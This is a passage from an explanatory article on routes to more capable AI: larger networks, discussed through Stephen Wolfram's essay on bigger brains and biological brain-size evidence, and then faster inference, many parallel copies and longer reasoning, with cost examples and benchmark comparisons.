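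Leads of any kind have become short. GPT-4 was at the top of the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Rivals have so far matched any gain from a larger network within months, either by building one as large or by finding a cheaper way to get the same result.

### What a bigger brain might add

Benchmarks compare existing models, so they cannot show what a mind far larger than ours would be like. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram considers a brain with 100 trillion neurons, about a thousand times as many as a human has. The essay is speculation that draws on his work as a physicist and as the designer of a programming language.

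Wolfram starts from what he calls computational irreducibility, the idea that for many systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. Brains cope because the world contains regularities that let them skip steps, as when someone predicts where a ball will land without tracing its whole path. Each concept captures one of these regularities, and Wolfram expects a bigger brain to hold more concepts.

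A human language has about 30,000 common words. A brain with room for millions could express in one word what takes us a phrase. But the words would take longer to learn, and it would be harder to adjust a meaning slightly, as we do by changing one word in a phrase. A larger working memory would allow more deeply nested sentences. A bigger brain might also control more moving parts at once. People, for example, could not fly quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors, until digital controllers took over most of the task. Nobody can now learn the basics of every field, so a bigger brain might find analogies between distant subjects that we miss. Wolfram also expects it to get further with abstract ideas that build on other abstract ideas.

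He sees several limits. No finite brain can escape irreducibility, and he suspects that some very abstract ideas are beyond anything that works like a brain. Extra neurons would not change the basic design, in which the brain turns a huge amount of sensory information into a single stream of decisions. A mind would need a different architecture to follow several trains of thought at once, and it would probably decide more slowly because it would have more information to process for each decision.

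Wolfram's argument that greater size would bring more concepts is plausible, and it fits the finding that larger open models know more facts. His argument that it would bring entirely new abilities is weaker. He points out that artificial networks passed a series of thresholds as they grew, but they also had more data and better training. He treats language as an ability that appeared somewhere between the size of a cat's brain and ours, but grants that cats may lack it only because they are not equipped to speak. Some of the benefits he describes do not require greater size. People and language models can both use software for irreducible calculations, and teaching helps people understand ideas that once seemed too abstract.

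In real brains, size alone seems to have a modest effect. Among people, brain size correlates only weakly with intelligence test scores. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would mean that brain volume accounts for 4 percent of the variation. Neanderthals had larger brains than we do, and elephants have much larger ones. Biologists often correct for body size by dividing a species' brain weight by the weight expected for a mammal that big, which gives 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins and 0.5 for oxen. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that intelligence across species correlates tightly only with the number of neurons in the cortex together with the speed of their signals. The pilot whale does not fit easily with the part about neuron number, because it has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a person. The part about speed has some support from two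 2009 studies, one with only 29 subjects, which found that people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memories.

### Speed, copies and longer thinking

A developer who wants a more capable system can also run the same network faster, run more copies of it, or let it run longer on each problem. Each option avoids different limits that brains face and has its own drawbacks.

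| Route | Limits on brains that it avoids | Main costs for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Skull, birth canal, food for extra tissue | Memory, training computation, data, links between chips |
| Faster network | Slow axons, slow firing of neurons | Memory bandwidth, fewer users sharing each reading of the parameters |
| More copies | A separate childhood for every brain | Chips, memory for each copy's context, coordination |
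| Longer thinking | Fatigue, small working memory | More tokens, more stored context, waiting time |

Anthropic sells speed as a separate option. Fable 5.2's fast mode writes up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token, so an hour of continuous writing costs up to five times as much. The answers should be about as good, so the fast mode is mainly valuable to someone who is waiting for them.

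Copies of a network help most when people can divide a task into parts or check many attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 92 percent. Copies share their faults, however, so their attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes. If the network lacks an idea the problem requires, its chance of success may be zero, and then more copies will not help.

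Anthropic's demonstrations rely heavily on running many copies of a model. According to Journal du Net, 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents checked a proof of Fermat's last theorem by computer in 30 hours, whereas Opus 5.5 had completed 26 percent after 18 hours. At a constant rate, Opus 5.5 would have needed about 69 hours. Hindustan Times reports that in another test, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. If 1,000 agents worked the whole time, that was about 22 years of agent time. Both results are Anthropic's accounts of its own product. They don't show how much the copies contributed, because neither includes how a single agent would have done with more time.

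The effect of longer thinking is easier to compare with that of size, because some developers release the same network in two forms. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The version that reasons at length before it answers scored 144.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the version that does not scored 139.0. This gap of almost six points is larger than the gain from the 11-fold increase in size within Qwen 3.5. Part of the gap may come from differences in training, since a network has to learn to use long chains of reasoning well.

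More time cannot replace size completely. A large network may immediately recognise a pattern that a small one has to work out step by step, and the small one may never find it if its training left out the relevant knowledge. Wolfram's brain with more concepts would have this kind of advantage. But speed, copies and longer thinking have a practical advantage, because a company can buy them for a single hard problem and stop paying when it is solved. A larger network has to be trained before anyone knows how much better it will be, and it costs more to run even on easy questions.
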